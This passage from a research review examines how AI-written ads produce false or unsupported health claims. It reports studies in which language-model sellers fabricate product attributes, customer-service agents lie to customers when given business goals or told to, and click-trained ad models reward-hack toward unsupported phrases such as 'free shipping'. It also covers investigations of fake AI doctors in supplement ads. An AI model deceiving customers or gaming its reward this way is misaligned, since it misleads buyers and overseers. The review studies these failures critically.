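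The researchers also varied the sellers' objective in shorter Amazon runs. In the honest version, they added a one-sentence request that sellers claim only what their tool returned. In the pressure version, a seller's revenue depended entirely on being selected.

| Seller model | Objective | Unsupported claims per description | Buyers' success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Original | 3.9 | 41% |
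| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Honest | 0.8 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Pressure | 5.4 | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Original | 0.5 | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Honest | 0.6 | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Pressure | 0.5 | 92% |

As with El and Zou's trained sales models, results depended heavily on the model. Every seller had the same incentive and information, and false claims could win buyers, but four of the five models mostly made claims that their evidence supported.

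### Instructions to be honest and to win

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit from asking for honesty. Four models from 2024 and 2025 wrote listings for products from real brand catalogs after seeing some of each product's true attributes and competitors' listings. The prompt told them to list only attributes the product really had, but under competitive pressure 63% to 80% of the attributes they added had no basis in the product's full record. The researchers name "clinically tested" as a claim a merchant might invent, but they report no separate results for health products.

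Other parts of the prompt conflicted with the honesty instruction. One version made beating competitors the seller's only objective and required it to match or exceed what the top sellers listed. Another told the seller to ignore generic disclaimers, which a model could take to include the request for honesty. The experiment therefore mostly tests which instruction a model follows when two conflict. A real advertiser could easily write such a prompt by accident, for example if its legal department added one line and its marketing department added the other.

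Yang and colleagues tried six wordings of the honesty instruction, including a polite request, an ethical appeal and a checklist. Only a warning that false claims would lead to complaints and penalties helped much, and only with GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even with that warning, 48% of the attributes added by GPT-4.1-mini and 43% of those added by Gemini 2.5 Flash were false.

Fabrication was negligible when a seller's product differed from its competitors' but rose sharply when many sellers offered the same product. Supplements may be close to the worst case because many brands sell nearly identical products, such as magnesium capsules, and a brand with no real advantage can stand out in its ads only by inventing one.

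The AI buyers did little to discourage this. When Yang and colleagues offered them the same product with and without invented features, even the most skeptical model chose the listing with one invented feature 80% of the time. The buyers were told to pick the best value from the listed attributes, so they had no particular reason to be suspicious. *Persuaded, Not Informed* (Balakavi, 2026) found similar trust in seven models that read transcripts of sales calls. In 31 cases the sales representative gave a false assurance about the budget or schedule, and the models, which had nothing to check the transcripts against, accepted 87% to 97% of them. People reading a supplement ad often can't check its claims either, but they know that ads exaggerate, so these experiments may overstate how well false claims sell.

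### Penalties that depend on buyers noticing

Yang and colleagues also tested whether customer complaints could keep sellers honest. Their simulated platform lowered a seller's rating, and therefore its sales, when complaints exceeded a threshold. This alone barely changed what the models wrote. Fabrication fell substantially only when a seller whose rating had fallen also received a note saying that its last change was hurting its sales. When a version of the note stayed in the prompt, the share of added attributes that were false fell by about 60 percentage points in the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two.

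For supplements the weak point is the complaints. The platform has to tolerate some, because satisfied customers occasionally complain by mistake. In the researchers' model, the share of its added claims that a seller can fabricate without a penalty is

tolerance × mistaken complaint rate ÷ (misled buyers' complaint rate − mistaken complaint rate)

Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain and the platform tolerates a complaint rate 1.5 times as high, or 7.5%. A seller can then fabricate about 6% of its added claims if half of misled buyers complain, and 50% if only a tenth of them do. Buyers who can't tell that a capsule did nothing will complain about as rarely as satisfied ones, so the penalty no longer limits fabrication.

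Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested deposits as a way to reduce false advertising. Their sellers, all run by GPT-4o, decided both what quality to supply and what quality to advertise. An honest sale of a high-quality product earned $4, and selling a low-quality product as high quality earned $6. With only customer ratings to restrain the sellers, an average of 46 of 357 sales per run were low-quality goods advertised as high quality. When sellers could back their claims with a deposit, these false sales fell to 14 of 462. The deposit for a claim of high quality was $8, and a buyer who successfully challenged the claim received it minus a $1 fee.

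The researchers probed the sellers' plans in the ratings-only market and found that every plan included exploiting the final rounds, when bad ratings could no longer hurt the seller. Bad ratings can't hurt an ad version that runs for only a few days, even at the start of its run.

Lei and colleagues modeled their market on an experiment by Mehta and colleagues (2025) in which AI sellers also deceived human buyers and deposits reduced the cheating. But buyers in the simulation learn a product's true quality as soon as they own it. A single buyer of a magnesium supplement cannot check whether it relieves fatigue, even if a laboratory can confirm that a capsule contains 200 mg. Deposits would work for health claims only if someone judged the claims against clinical evidence.

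### Models that lie when the company benefits

In all of these market experiments, sellers competed for customers. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, tested 18 models without competition, as customer service agents. The cases included refunds, debt collection and health insurance claims. Before each conversation, the researchers asked the model a neutral question about what the company owed the customer. They scored only the cases where the model answered correctly, so ignorance couldn't explain a false denial.

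In one condition, the prompt gave the model a business goal that favored denying the customer's claim but did not mention lying. In another, it told the model to deny the claim and give a false explanation. The table shows how often some of the models lied. The ranges cover simulated customers with low, medium and high trust in the agent.

| Model | Business goal only | Instruction to lie |
|---|---|---|
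| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36–38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–16% | 86–88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36–39% | 84–88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52–54% | 86–87% |

On average, the 18 models lied in about a quarter of cases when given only a business goal and in 69% when instructed to lie. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, seldom lies unless told to, but usually does so on request. A seller that wants honest ads might find it acceptable, but a regulator worried about dishonest sellers would not.

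Gemini 3.5 Flash lied much more often than its predecessor when it had only a business goal, so a newer model is not necessarily more honest. Results from one setting also may not apply to another. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied most often in this test, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a later model from the same company, added few unsupported claims in Tang and colleagues' markets. This may be because the models differ or because the tasks do. A company's refund policy is much clearer than the evidence on a supplement.

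Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned some open models toward outcomes that favored the company. This did not significantly increase how often they lied, unlike in the courtroom and shopping experiments, where the increases were large. The training runs were small, so they are weak evidence that such training is safe.

### A sales role without an order to exaggerate

Even a prompt that asks for responsible selling can lead a model to make promises it can't keep. For *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, Tannenbaum (2026) gave five invented shopping cases to GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. The model answered each case twice, once as a truthful general assistant and once as a responsible sales representative whose job included proposing a specific next step.

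As a sales representative, the model proposed a concrete next step in all five cases, compared with two in its other role. It made offers it could not carry out, such as shipping a cable or holding a venue, in four cases instead of two. It chose a suitable product in three cases in both roles. When one customer said they might outgrow an office after six months, the sales version recommended a 24-month contract.

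With five cases, these differences could easily be due to chance. Tannenbaum calculates a p-value of 0.25 for the increase in next steps, and the evidence for the smaller increase in empty offers is weaker still. The model was asked for next steps but had no tools for booking or shipping, so some empty offers were almost inevitable. Tannenbaum's company also has commercial ties to Javo, a specialized AI sales agent, so it has an interest in showing that general models sell badly.

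*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) found a related trade-off between honesty and sales in a simulation with an AI salesperson and an AI buyer. Personality prompts made the salesperson more or less honest, and the more honest versions generally had lower sales scores. Liang and colleagues found that, in older models, all four kinds of misleading language they studied became more common when they framed the task as a principal-agent problem, in which someone acts for a party whose interests may differ from their own. An advertising agency's model is in this situation whenever it writes copy for a client.

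### False health claims on request

No published study seems to have given current models a supplement's fact sheet, asked them for ads and counted the unsupported claims. The closest test is *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (2026), in which Modi, Alex and colleagues asked six chatbots in November 2025 for false content about notorious medical myths, such as alkaline diets curing cancer. They counted an answer as disinformation only if it presented the myth as fact, without a correction or disclaimer.

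When the researchers asked directly, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produced no disinformation in 30 attempts each. Copilot and Meta AI each produced it 14 times, and Grok 19 times. The researchers then disguised the requests by asking for a character's words or a piece of fiction. ChatGPT and Claude still produced none, but Gemini produced it in 58 of 60 attempts. Requests for ads could have a similar effect, since asking for a happy customer's testimonial is also asking for a character's words.

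The results are probably a poor guide to ordinary supplement ads. A model that has learned to reject "alkaline diets cure cancer" may still write "supports healthy energy" for a capsule that has never been tested in a trial, and few people would call that phrase disinformation. The test also covered whole products, including any filters around the model. Copilot ran on GPT-5 and ChatGPT on the closely related GPT-5.1, but their results were very different. A business that connects its ad software directly to a model may not get the filters that protect a chatbot's users.

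Tang and colleagues propose a test that would suit supplements better. Researchers give a model accurate product information, a reason to overstate it, and instructions that don't mention honesty, then count the claims that contradict the information. For the magnesium capsule, they would also have to count omissions, such as failing to mention its interaction with osteoporosis drugs.

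## Field trials that train ad writers on real clicks

Meta, Microsoft, Baidu and Alibaba have all deployed ad-writing models trained on how real people responded to ads. Their live tests found gains in clicks or conversions of roughly 1% to 9%, but none measured whether the winning ads were truthful. The best evidence on accuracy comes from offline experiments at Microsoft and Baidu, where training for clicks or conversions without a check on content made the ads much worse on measures related to accuracy. Both companies added rewards to prevent this in the versions they deployed.

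### Meta's test with 35,000 advertisers

Meta's Text Generation tool suggests new versions of an advertiser's existing ad. To train AdLlama, a model for this tool, Jiang and colleagues used past campaigns in which advertisers had tried several human-written texts while keeping everything else the same, including the image and target audience. Any real difference in clicks therefore came from the wording. The researchers formed about 7 million pairs of texts and trained a reward model to predict which text in each pair had the higher click-through rate.

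The reward model picked the text with the higher measured CTR in about 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. That is better than it sounds, because chance determines the result for many pairs. Each text had at least 2,000 impressions. If two texts with true CTRs of 3.1% and 3.3% had exactly 2,000 each, the better one would have the higher measured CTR only about 64% of the time, so even a model that always picked the better text would often be marked wrong.

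The researchers then trained a Llama 2 model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, using the KL and length penalties described earlier. The predicted scores kept rising, but after a while the texts became irrelevant or repetitive, which Jiang and colleagues call reward hacking. To avoid it, they chose among saved versions of the model using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human ratings. The second model can help detect text that scores well only because of errors in the first, but probably not false claims that people do click on.

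The live test ran for ten weeks in early 2024. Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or an older model that imitated a curated set of ads. The advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The p-value was 0.03, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from under 1% to about 13%. These advertisers also created 18.5% more ad variations, but not more ads.

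The CTR figures cover all new ads that sought an immediate response, including any that people wrote without AI help, so the effect on AI-written text alone may have been larger. The test shows an increase in clicks but provides no evidence about sales, because sales data were too sparse to train on.

Jiang and colleagues report no measure of truthfulness. They name creativity and following an advertiser's instructions as goals for later versions, but not accuracy. Meta could probably measure accuracy from data it already has. The tool works from the advertiser's original text, so Meta could count the specific factual claims that AdLlama and the older model each added, and see whether training on clicks made fabrication more common.

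Advertisers were the main safeguard, since they had to select each suggestion before it could run and could edit it first. This should work well for a claim like "free shipping", which any shop owner can easily check. A supplement seller may not know what trials of the supplement found, or may prefer the stronger claim. The increase in variations suggests that advertisers were happy with AdLlama's suggestions, but it doesn't show that they checked them.

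Only about 4% of the advertisers were in healthcare, pharmaceuticals or biotechnology, and the researchers give no separate result for them. Supplement sellers may also have been in other categories, such as consumer packaged goods.

### Training on the model's own ads

AdLlama learned from one fixed set of human-written ads, so clicks on any exaggeration it invented were never used to train it. Jiang and colleagues suggest also training the model on clicks from its own ads, and researchers at Alibaba have already built a system that learns from the results of AI-written text.

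*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes product titles for a large shopping platform. A model wrote a million titles for 200,000 products, each in the style of a successful title for a similar product. The platform showed them to shoppers alongside human-written titles for two weeks. The researchers then trained the model on 500,000 pairs in which the AI-written title had the higher click-through rate.

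They gave more weight to large wins, and less to wins that did not recur in a parallel test of the same titles. This reduces the influence of luck, but a false claim would keep its full weight if it attracted clicks in both tests.

In a new test on a million other products, the trained model's titles beat the human-written ones 60% of the time and had a 4.8% higher click-through rate (CTR). Titles from a model given only a simple prompt had a 9.8% lower CTR than the human-written ones. After Alibaba deployed the trained model on all of the platform's traffic in late 2024, CTR rose by 1.1% and revenue per thousand impressions by 1.0%.

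Chen and colleagues evaluate clicks, revenue and variety, but not accuracy. Their method copies successful styles and could easily copy claims as well. For example, it might copy "clinically tested" from another brand's title into the title for a magnesium capsule. If the new title won clicks, it could become a training example.

Alibaba had seen fabrication in an earlier system, *CREATER* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2022), which was trained on A/B test results to turn customer reviews into ads. According to Murakami and colleagues, about 5% to 10% of its ads contained unfaithful information. Reviews would also be a risky source for supplement ads even if the model copied them perfectly. A customer may sincerely write that a capsule cured her migraine, but the FTC doesn't accept customers' reports as evidence for a health claim.

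Other companies have tried variations on this idea. Yahoo's *Learning to Create Better Ads* used pairs of weaker and stronger ads from many advertisers' A/B tests as training data. At Amazon, Kanungo and colleagues (2022) grouped headlines by CTR and included the group in the model's input. Jiang and colleagues cite several smaller experiments that preceded their own, including 2024 work by Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra, who used A/B tests to improve a language model's marketing emails.

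A newer system at Meta leaves the ad-writing model unchanged and uses live tests to choose the best ad. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026), a model writes variations on human-written ads, a second model predicts which are worth testing, and the platform moves traffic away from weak ads during the test. In one experiment, the ad with the highest predicted score finished 43rd out of 50.

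That result is a good reason to trust real clicks over predicted ones. It also means a final live test can remove ads whose predicted clicks were too high and keep the ads people do click on, whether or not their claims are true.

### Microsoft's rewritten health ads

The Microsoft system that Youngmann and colleagues built is the closest of these to health claims, because its 114,000 training ads all came from searches about symptoms and preventive health, including weight loss. Its 32% gain in clicks is somewhat uncertain, because the live test in 2020 covered only 20 ads and had a p-value of 0.04. Each ad ran until it had at least 300 impressions, and the researchers chose the ads from those that a ranking model predicted would beat the originals.

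The gain also applies only to rewriting existing ads. Ads that another model wrote directly from web pages drew 28% fewer clicks than the human-written ones, and rewriting the model-written ads raised their clicks to about the human level.

The rewriting model was trained on pairs of ads that appeared for the same search, with the less-clicked ad as the input and the more-clicked ad as the target. The two ads could come from different companies. Unlike Meta's pairs, which isolate the effect of wording, these pairs teach the model to turn one seller's ad into something a competitor with a more-clicked ad might say. If evidence supports the competitor's product but not the seller's, the rewritten ad can be misleading even though both training ads were accurate.

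The researchers replaced medical conditions, treatments and numbers with placeholders so that the model could apply what it learned about one condition to another. Murakami and colleagues consider this a way to reduce fabrication. It stops the model from inventing a disease or a brand name, but the model can still add a promise to the ad.

One original ad invited people to search for the "best remedy for cough". The rewritten version offered a number of "effective" remedies "that can help you". Another original offered facts about the shingles vaccine, and the new version added "get expert advice now!" The web pages may have supported these additions, but the rewriting model worked only from the ads. Where a number was missing, the researchers suggest that advertisers could fill in 10, the most common number in the data, so an ad might offer ten remedies when the page lists six.

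Youngmann and colleagues measured clicks, emotional tone, calls to action and certain persuasive words, but not accuracy. They left it to advertisers to check that the ads kept their original meaning.

Their results suggest that a model can learn from health ads to use persuasive words. Human-written ads with words such as "best", "top" or "most" had a CTR 33% higher than other ads for the same search, and those with "official", "guarantee" or "return" had a CTR 28% higher. Well-known brands may use these words more often and attract clicks for other reasons, so the words themselves may raise CTR by less than these figures suggest. The rewriting model used both groups of words more often than human writers did.

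### "Free" and "official" on Bing

Another Microsoft team trained a model to write search ads from product pages, and the model learned to use such words without support. This is the system with the "free shipping" problem described earlier. *Reinforcing Pretrained Models for Generating Attractive Text Advertisements* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2021) measures how large the problem was.

The reward came from a click-prediction model trained on more than 200 million examples of how Bing users responded to human-written ads. The researchers looked for the common words and phrases that most raised the predicted click rate, then chose which ones to restrict. Their list included "free ship", "lowest price", "best", "official" and any word containing a number. The ad-writing model lost points if it used one of these without support on the product page. For less sensitive words, such as "official"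 and "top", support in the advertiser's own ad was also enough.

| Training | Predicted click rate | Ads with an unsupported phrase from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written ads only | 0.290 | 7.4% |
| Human-written ads, then clicks without the penalty | 0.357 | 84.0% |
| Human-written ads, then clicks with the penalty | 0.312 | 0.5% |

When the model also received the user's search query, the share of ads with unsupported phrases was 89% without the penalty and 4% with it. This is much stronger evidence than the three extra pitches per thousand in El and Zou's experiment, because the reward came from real people's clicks and the last two rows differ only in the penalty.

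The 84% still overstates how many ads were false. The researchers picked phrases that raised the score, so these were the phrases the model was most likely to overuse. Some uses of "official" may also have been true, for example in an ad for a brand's own shop when the shop's page didn't contain the word.

No users saw the ads from the model without the penalty, so its higher click rate is only a prediction. The prediction is plausible for a phrase like "free shipping", because people decide whether to click before they reach the product page, when a false offer looks the same as a true one.

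The penalty removed about two-thirds of the gain in predicted clicks, but the restricted model was still profitable. Microsoft added the model's ads to the pool that Bing chose from, and in a live test of almost nine days, clicks per results page rose by 1.3% and revenue by 1.7%.

Human judges also compared 1,000 of the restricted model's ads with the advertisers' pages or websites. They rated about 5% as inaccurate, ten times the share that broke the phrase rules. The model trained only on human-written ads did slightly worse, at nearly 7%. The judges didn't rate ads from the model trained without the penalty, so its inaccuracy rate is unknown.

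A list like this would catch "energy back in 7 days" if the magnesium seller's page didn't mention a 7, but it would miss "cures migraine", which contains none of the listed words. Ads are also checked against the seller's page, which is assumed to be true, so a false claim copied from the page would pass.

### Conversions and health ads at Baidu

An experiment at the Chinese search company Baidu suggests that training on purchases and sign-ups is not safer than training on clicks, even though an ad that disappoints people on the next page earns nothing. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 400,000 search ads, with a reward for the predicted share of impressions that lead to a click and then a conversion.

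They added rewards one at a time and compared the models after 150 training steps. The content score in the table combines correctness, relevance to the advertiser's business, and avoidance of risky content such as exaggerated or misleading claims.

| Rewards used in training | Predicted conversion rate | Content score |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.881 |
| The above and conversions | 0.450% | 0.658 |
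| The above and variety | 0.320% | 0.621 |
| The above and content | 0.184% | 0.935 |

Adding the conversion reward more than tripled the predicted conversion rate but lowered the content score by a quarter. The content reward then raised the content score above its level before the conversion reward was added, but the predicted conversion rate fell from 0.320% to 0.184%. This drop erased about 70% of the improvement over the first model, close to the two-thirds lost with Microsoft's penalty.

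The similarity may be a coincidence, and both figures depend on predictions that could be wrong. Without a check on content, a model may find odd texts that the predictor overrates, as AdLlama did when it became repetitive. If that happened here, the checks removed predicted gains that would never have appeared in real sales. The content score also combines several problems, so some of its drop may come from off-topic ads rather than false claims.

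The deployed model used all of these rewards, and penalized risky words and overused phrases at the point where they appeared. In a live test, its conversion rate was 9.2% higher than that of Baidu's original system. About 94% of its ads passed the platform's automated compliance screening, compared with 73% for the original system and 83% for a later system trained on ads that got many clicks. Conversions and compliance can therefore improve together when the older system is poor at both. Passing the screening doesn't show that an ad is true, especially since the model was also trained to avoid words on a list of risky terms.

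All three sample ads in Wang and colleagues' paper are about health. For a search about weight loss, the older ad says that fat cells renew themselves every 90 days and that three months of good habits will make the body naturally lean. The new ad drops both statements and gives the more cautious advice to lose 0.5 to 1 kg a week at first.

The new ad about childhood myopia is harder to judge. It tells parents that myopia doesn't have to mean a lifetime of glasses if they act during a "critical window", but the treatments it describes are only meant to slow the condition. A parent could easily conclude that prompt treatment will make glasses unnecessary, although the ad never says so. A filter for risky words would find little to catch here, and the urgency gives people a reason to book an appointment.

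### News headlines

News sites have optimized headlines in the same way for years. Upworthy, for example, wrote several headlines for each article, showed them to different readers and counted the clicks. *LOLA* (2024) uses 17,681 of these tests, with 277 million impressions, to develop a method for running such experiments with the help of language models.

Researchers could rate how faithfully each headline in the Upworthy data describes its article, then check whether the less faithful headlines won more often. This would help answer a question that the advertising trials leave open, but the answer would only partly apply to supplements, because readers find out within seconds that a headline was misleading and may avoid the site afterwards.

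*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) tries to make headlines more attractive without exaggerating. Its method strengthens chosen features of a headline but requires the new version to keep the original meaning and give each point its proper emphasis. The emphasis requirement is especially relevant to health ads, because an ad that devoted most of its space to one small migraine study would violate it even if the description of the study were correct.

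## Observed health advertising and platform data

The companies in the field trials measured clicks without checking whether the ads were true. In 2026, journalists collected AI-made health ads from social networks and found many false or unsupported claims, but they had little information about which versions had performed better.

In most of the documented cases, sellers seem to have chosen the deception themselves, and any testing mainly helped them find a face or story to go with it. An ad that many people see has usually survived some kind of selection, but this does not show that conversion optimization produced its misleading health claims. A seller who decides to lie from the start will also fill a platform with false ads, even if clicks do not influence their content.

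### Invented doctors, singing cartoons and weeping women

For a video investigation in July 2026, the New York Times reviewed hundreds of supplement ads featuring AI-generated doctors, healers and influencers. Kaur's *Your Wife Won't Recognise You* reproduces much of the video's narration. Many of the ads appeared to target older women. In one, a woman who is not a real customer shows how she looks on days 1, 50 and 77 of taking beetroot. Another describes giving a herbal supplement to 100 people with stage 3 kidney disease and claims that it helped more than medication, which is as bold a disease claim as "cures migraine".

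TikTok told the newspaper it had been banning accounts that make misleading health claims, and Meta said it labels AI-generated content. Both companies removed examples that the reporters sent them. Ambrosia Brands, which owns the supplement brand Rosabella, did not respond. The reporters were looking for AI-generated ads, so their hundreds of examples can't show what share of supplement ads are AI-made or false.

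CNN examined one seller, the supplement company Resilia, in October 2026. Andrew reports in *The new frontier for ads is racist cartoon AI musical microdrama* that the company launched more than 8,000 ads on Google's platforms in a year and a half, or about 15 a day. About 7,000 of them were on YouTube, and Meta was running about 480 more. In the ads, AI-generated cartoon characters sing about discovering a secret to long life or weight loss, which turns out to be garlic or oregano oil. The stories are often built on ethnic stereotypes.

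One of these ads lasts seven minutes and doesn't name the product, garlic capsules, until more than six minutes in. A program that compared each sentence with a fact sheet would find mostly fiction about a landscaper and his employers. Under the FTC's "net impression" test, the story would probably still count as a claim that garlic prolongs life. Resilia sells the most popular oregano supplement on Amazon, but the ads may not explain the supplement's popularity.

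Futurism's report, also from October, concerns apps for people taking GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide, to lose weight. *GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products* (Dupré, 2026) describes individual TikTok posts and doesn't estimate how many there are. One account promotes Enzo, an app that reminds people to take their injections, with pictures of AI-generated women crying over kind messages from relatives. In one post, the message is from a sister who noticed the injection pens in the woman's bag. In another, a daughter who found the medicine in the fridge writes that her mother has been "way less tired lately".

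These posts contain almost no information about the app. The remark about tiredness implies a health benefit, but it comes from an invented daughter. The two posts have the same structure, with a different relative in each. A seller testing which relative gets the most clicks would produce posts like these, but so would a seller reusing a template.

### Kilo's fake experts

The largest investigation covers Kilo grupė, a Lithuanian company that has launched or invested in diet apps, supplements and other health products. Reporters from seven newsrooms analyzed more than 30,000 ads on Meta's platforms and found more than 70 invented doctors and health experts (Silverman, 2026, *The doctors weren’t real. The €400 million business was*).

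One ad had the headline "Cardiologist Warns: Stop These 3 Habits" but cited a gynecologist. It led to an article in which an endocrinologist and a neurologist recommended a diet app. None of these doctors existed. Ads for a device called Pulsetto said it could help treat symptoms of depression, and promotions for a sound therapy app said it could help treat alcoholism, but medical evidence supports neither claim.

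Indicator's *Inside the Kiloverse* counts at least 135,669 ads from seven Facebook pages linked to Kilo. The ads in the reporters' sample appeared 443 million times in the European Union, at an estimated cost of $4.5 million to $7.5 million. The average ad in the sample had about 14,000 impressions and cost roughly $140 to $230. That many impressions is enough for a rough comparison of clicks but not of purchases, as in the first section's example with 10,000 impressions per ad.

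The cardiologist ad appeared more than 76,000 times, over five times the average. This would make sense if more money went to ads that drew more clicks, but Kilo may simply have given that ad a larger budget.

After reporters began sending questions, Kilo announced it would withdraw five products, audit its subsidiaries' marketing and adopt new rules on synthetic content, according to Maldita.es' *Médicos falsos, apps de "bienestar" y un negocio millonario* (2026). The Spanish fact-checkers at Maldita.es had also reported 100 of the ads to Meta because impersonating a health professional is illegal in Spain, and Meta acted on 22 of them. A Meta spokesperson declined to comment on the record but pointed Silverman to the company's advertising standards.

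### What Google and outside researchers count

Google blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads in 2025, up from 5.1 billion in 2024. Google stopped over 99% of them before anyone saw them, according to PPC Land's *Google's 2025 Ads Safety Report*. Up to 83 million ads may have run before Google removed them, and the 8.3 billion total excludes any ads that Google never caught.

Google's *Ads Safety Report* lists 87.8 million of the removed ads, about 1% of the total, under "Healthcare and Medicines" and another 421.5 million under "Misrepresentation", which may include some false health claims. Neither figure measures how common such claims are, since removals can rise because of either more bad ads or better detection. *Sexual content is the top reason ads are being removed from Google* (Gray, 2026) quotes a Google vice president who calls the use of generative AI to "automate deceptive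 content at scale" a key trend, but the removal figures don't separate AI-made ads from others.

Researchers at Reset Tech, a nonprofit, searched Meta's public ad library and found more than 350,000 Facebook ads that ran between 2023 and 2026 for 390 unregulated supplements, or about 900 per product. The count isn't limited to AI-made ads. The Star's *Facebook has a health scam problem* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, quotes a German ad that promised "Diabetes will disappear in 2 days". Meta bans ads that claim to "cure, heal or eliminate" incurable diseases, and this promise means the same thing without using those verbs.

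Meta said it had removed the ads and pages in the report that broke its rules. About a third of the ads were still online when Reset Tech published its findings. Meta often removed single ads and left the account in place, so the account could quickly replace them. The researchers found only a few thousand similar ads on Google, but they noted that Meta's library is easier to search.

Sellers also reach people without paying for ads. Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (2026) identifies 232 Facebook accounts, with 81.5 million followers in total, that share AI-generated health content and promote products such as supplements. One claim is that fruit can "starve cancer". Counts of removed ads don't include these posts.

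Resemble AI, a company that sells software for detecting synthetic media, made the one attempt to measure AI use across many advertisers. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, reports that the company scanned 37,768 images and videos from Facebook and Instagram ads. Its software flagged 3,379 (8.9%) as AI-generated or manipulated, and the ad text mentioned AI for only two of those.

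Resemble AI profits if people worry about undisclosed AI, and it used its own product to classify files as fake. If the software wrongly flagged 2% of genuine files, those errors would make up about a fifth of all the files it flagged. The sample covered 509 companies in 26 industries, including furniture shops and airlines, so it isn't a study of health ads. Finding an AI-generated picture also doesn't show that an ad's claim is false, and a scan of pictures and videos can't detect false claims that a model wrote as text.

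### Meta's internal documents

In late 2024, Meta's staff projected that about 10% of the company's annual revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. They also estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion scam ads a day. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters revealed these figures in a November 2025 story, which the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* lists among the winning work.

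Meta called the estimates "overly inclusive" and pointed to improvements in enforcement, according to BestMediaInfo's *Meta made billions from scam ads, reports say; company disputes figures*. The estimates cover every kind of scam, including fake shops and illegal casinos, so the revenue from health products can't be separated out. Indicator describes an internal Meta study in which nearly 30% of ads from advertisers in China broke at least one Facebook policy. The violations included "shoddy health products", but there is no separate figure for them.

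According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Below that level, it charged suspected scammers higher prices, which it called penalty bids, as PPC Land's *Meta charged suspected fraudsters premium rates while earning billions from scam ads* explains. Advertisers rated 90% likely to be frauds could therefore continue to advertise, even though nine out of ten of them would be frauds if the estimates are accurate.

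Higher ad prices should reduce the number of scam ads, but they may favor the most effective ones. Suppose two ads each cost $10 per thousand impressions. One makes a mild exaggeration and brings in $12, and the other promises a cure and brings in $20. If Meta raises the price to $15, the mild ad loses money and disappears, while the cure ad stays profitable. This happens only if the stronger claim earns more, and the evidence on buyers leaves it uncertain whether extreme promises do.

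According to Manual do Usuário's *Facebook and Instagram are paradises for scammers, reveal Meta’s internal documents*, the Meta team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not supposed to reduce revenue by more than 0.15%. Under that limit, the team could have removed only about 1.5% of the business from scams and banned goods if it made up 10% of revenue, or 5% if it made up 3%.

Briefly's *Meta earns billions from scam ads, internal docs reveal* repeats another Reuters finding, that people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them because Meta's system personalizes ads to their interests. Someone with migraines who clicks on an ad for a miracle cure may then see several more. The platform's optimization therefore increases some people's exposure to scams, whatever the sellers intended. But the system only distributes existing ads, so personalization doesn't explain why sellers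 wrote them.

### The seller's lie or the optimizer's

The source of misleading claims can't be determined from the number of misleading ads on a platform. In the theory section's example, a 20% advantage in clicks raised the misleading share of impressions from 20% to about 61% in ten rounds. The mix would be the same if sellers had given misleading ads about 61% of impressions from the start and those ads had gained no extra clicks.

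Details of the ads can help distinguish the two. More than 3,000 ads in the Kilo sample quote Dr. Elizabeth Hartman, an endocrinologist who doesn't exist, and show her with at least 40 faces. If Kilo tested these ads against each other, it could have used the clicks to choose a face, but every version contained the same lie. A former marketing employee told Silverman that Kilo made "simply impossible" promises about its diet products to persuade people to subscribe. This is one anonymous person's account, but it describes a deliberate practice.

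Deepfakes of real experts also suggest an intent to deceive. A language model can invent a clinical trial without being asked, but someone has to choose which expert to copy. Full Fact's *Revealed* reports that Marion Nestle, an emeritus professor of nutrition at New York University, was among those who found fake versions of themselves promoting health products on Instagram.

Some of these methods are older than AI-written advertising. Eight in ten of the Kilo ads led to websites that looked like health news outlets, much like the fake news sites that the FTC went to court to stop in 2011. Human influencers leave out risks too. Nutritional Outlook describes a study of German influencers' Instagram posts about supplements in which none mentioned drug interactions or warned about overdoses. An AI-made ad that omits an interaction may therefore simply reflect common practice in the industry.

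Medvi, an online seller of medical treatment, is a poor example of optimization for the same reason. The New York Times had presented the company as an AI success story. Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* argues that AI had little to do with the company's growth, which came much more from fake doctors, deepfaked before-and-after photos and misleading ads. The article is a polemic, but if it is right, Medvi used AI to carry out an old kind of deception more cheaply. Nothing in the article suggests that testing the company's claims made them more false.

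### Copying the scripts that sell

The best evidence of selection comes from Rosabella, because people who made its ads explained their methods in public. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* describes a YouTube video in which a creator, Harry Chang, shows how he made an ad about a "Nigerian SECRET" for a clean liver. He copied the script from another account's video and changed it to suggest that people in Asia or Africa had long used the remedy. He then generated two women to present it and chose a voice from a list. The ad got 1.3 million views on TikTok, and Chang claims in his video's title that it made him $67,420.

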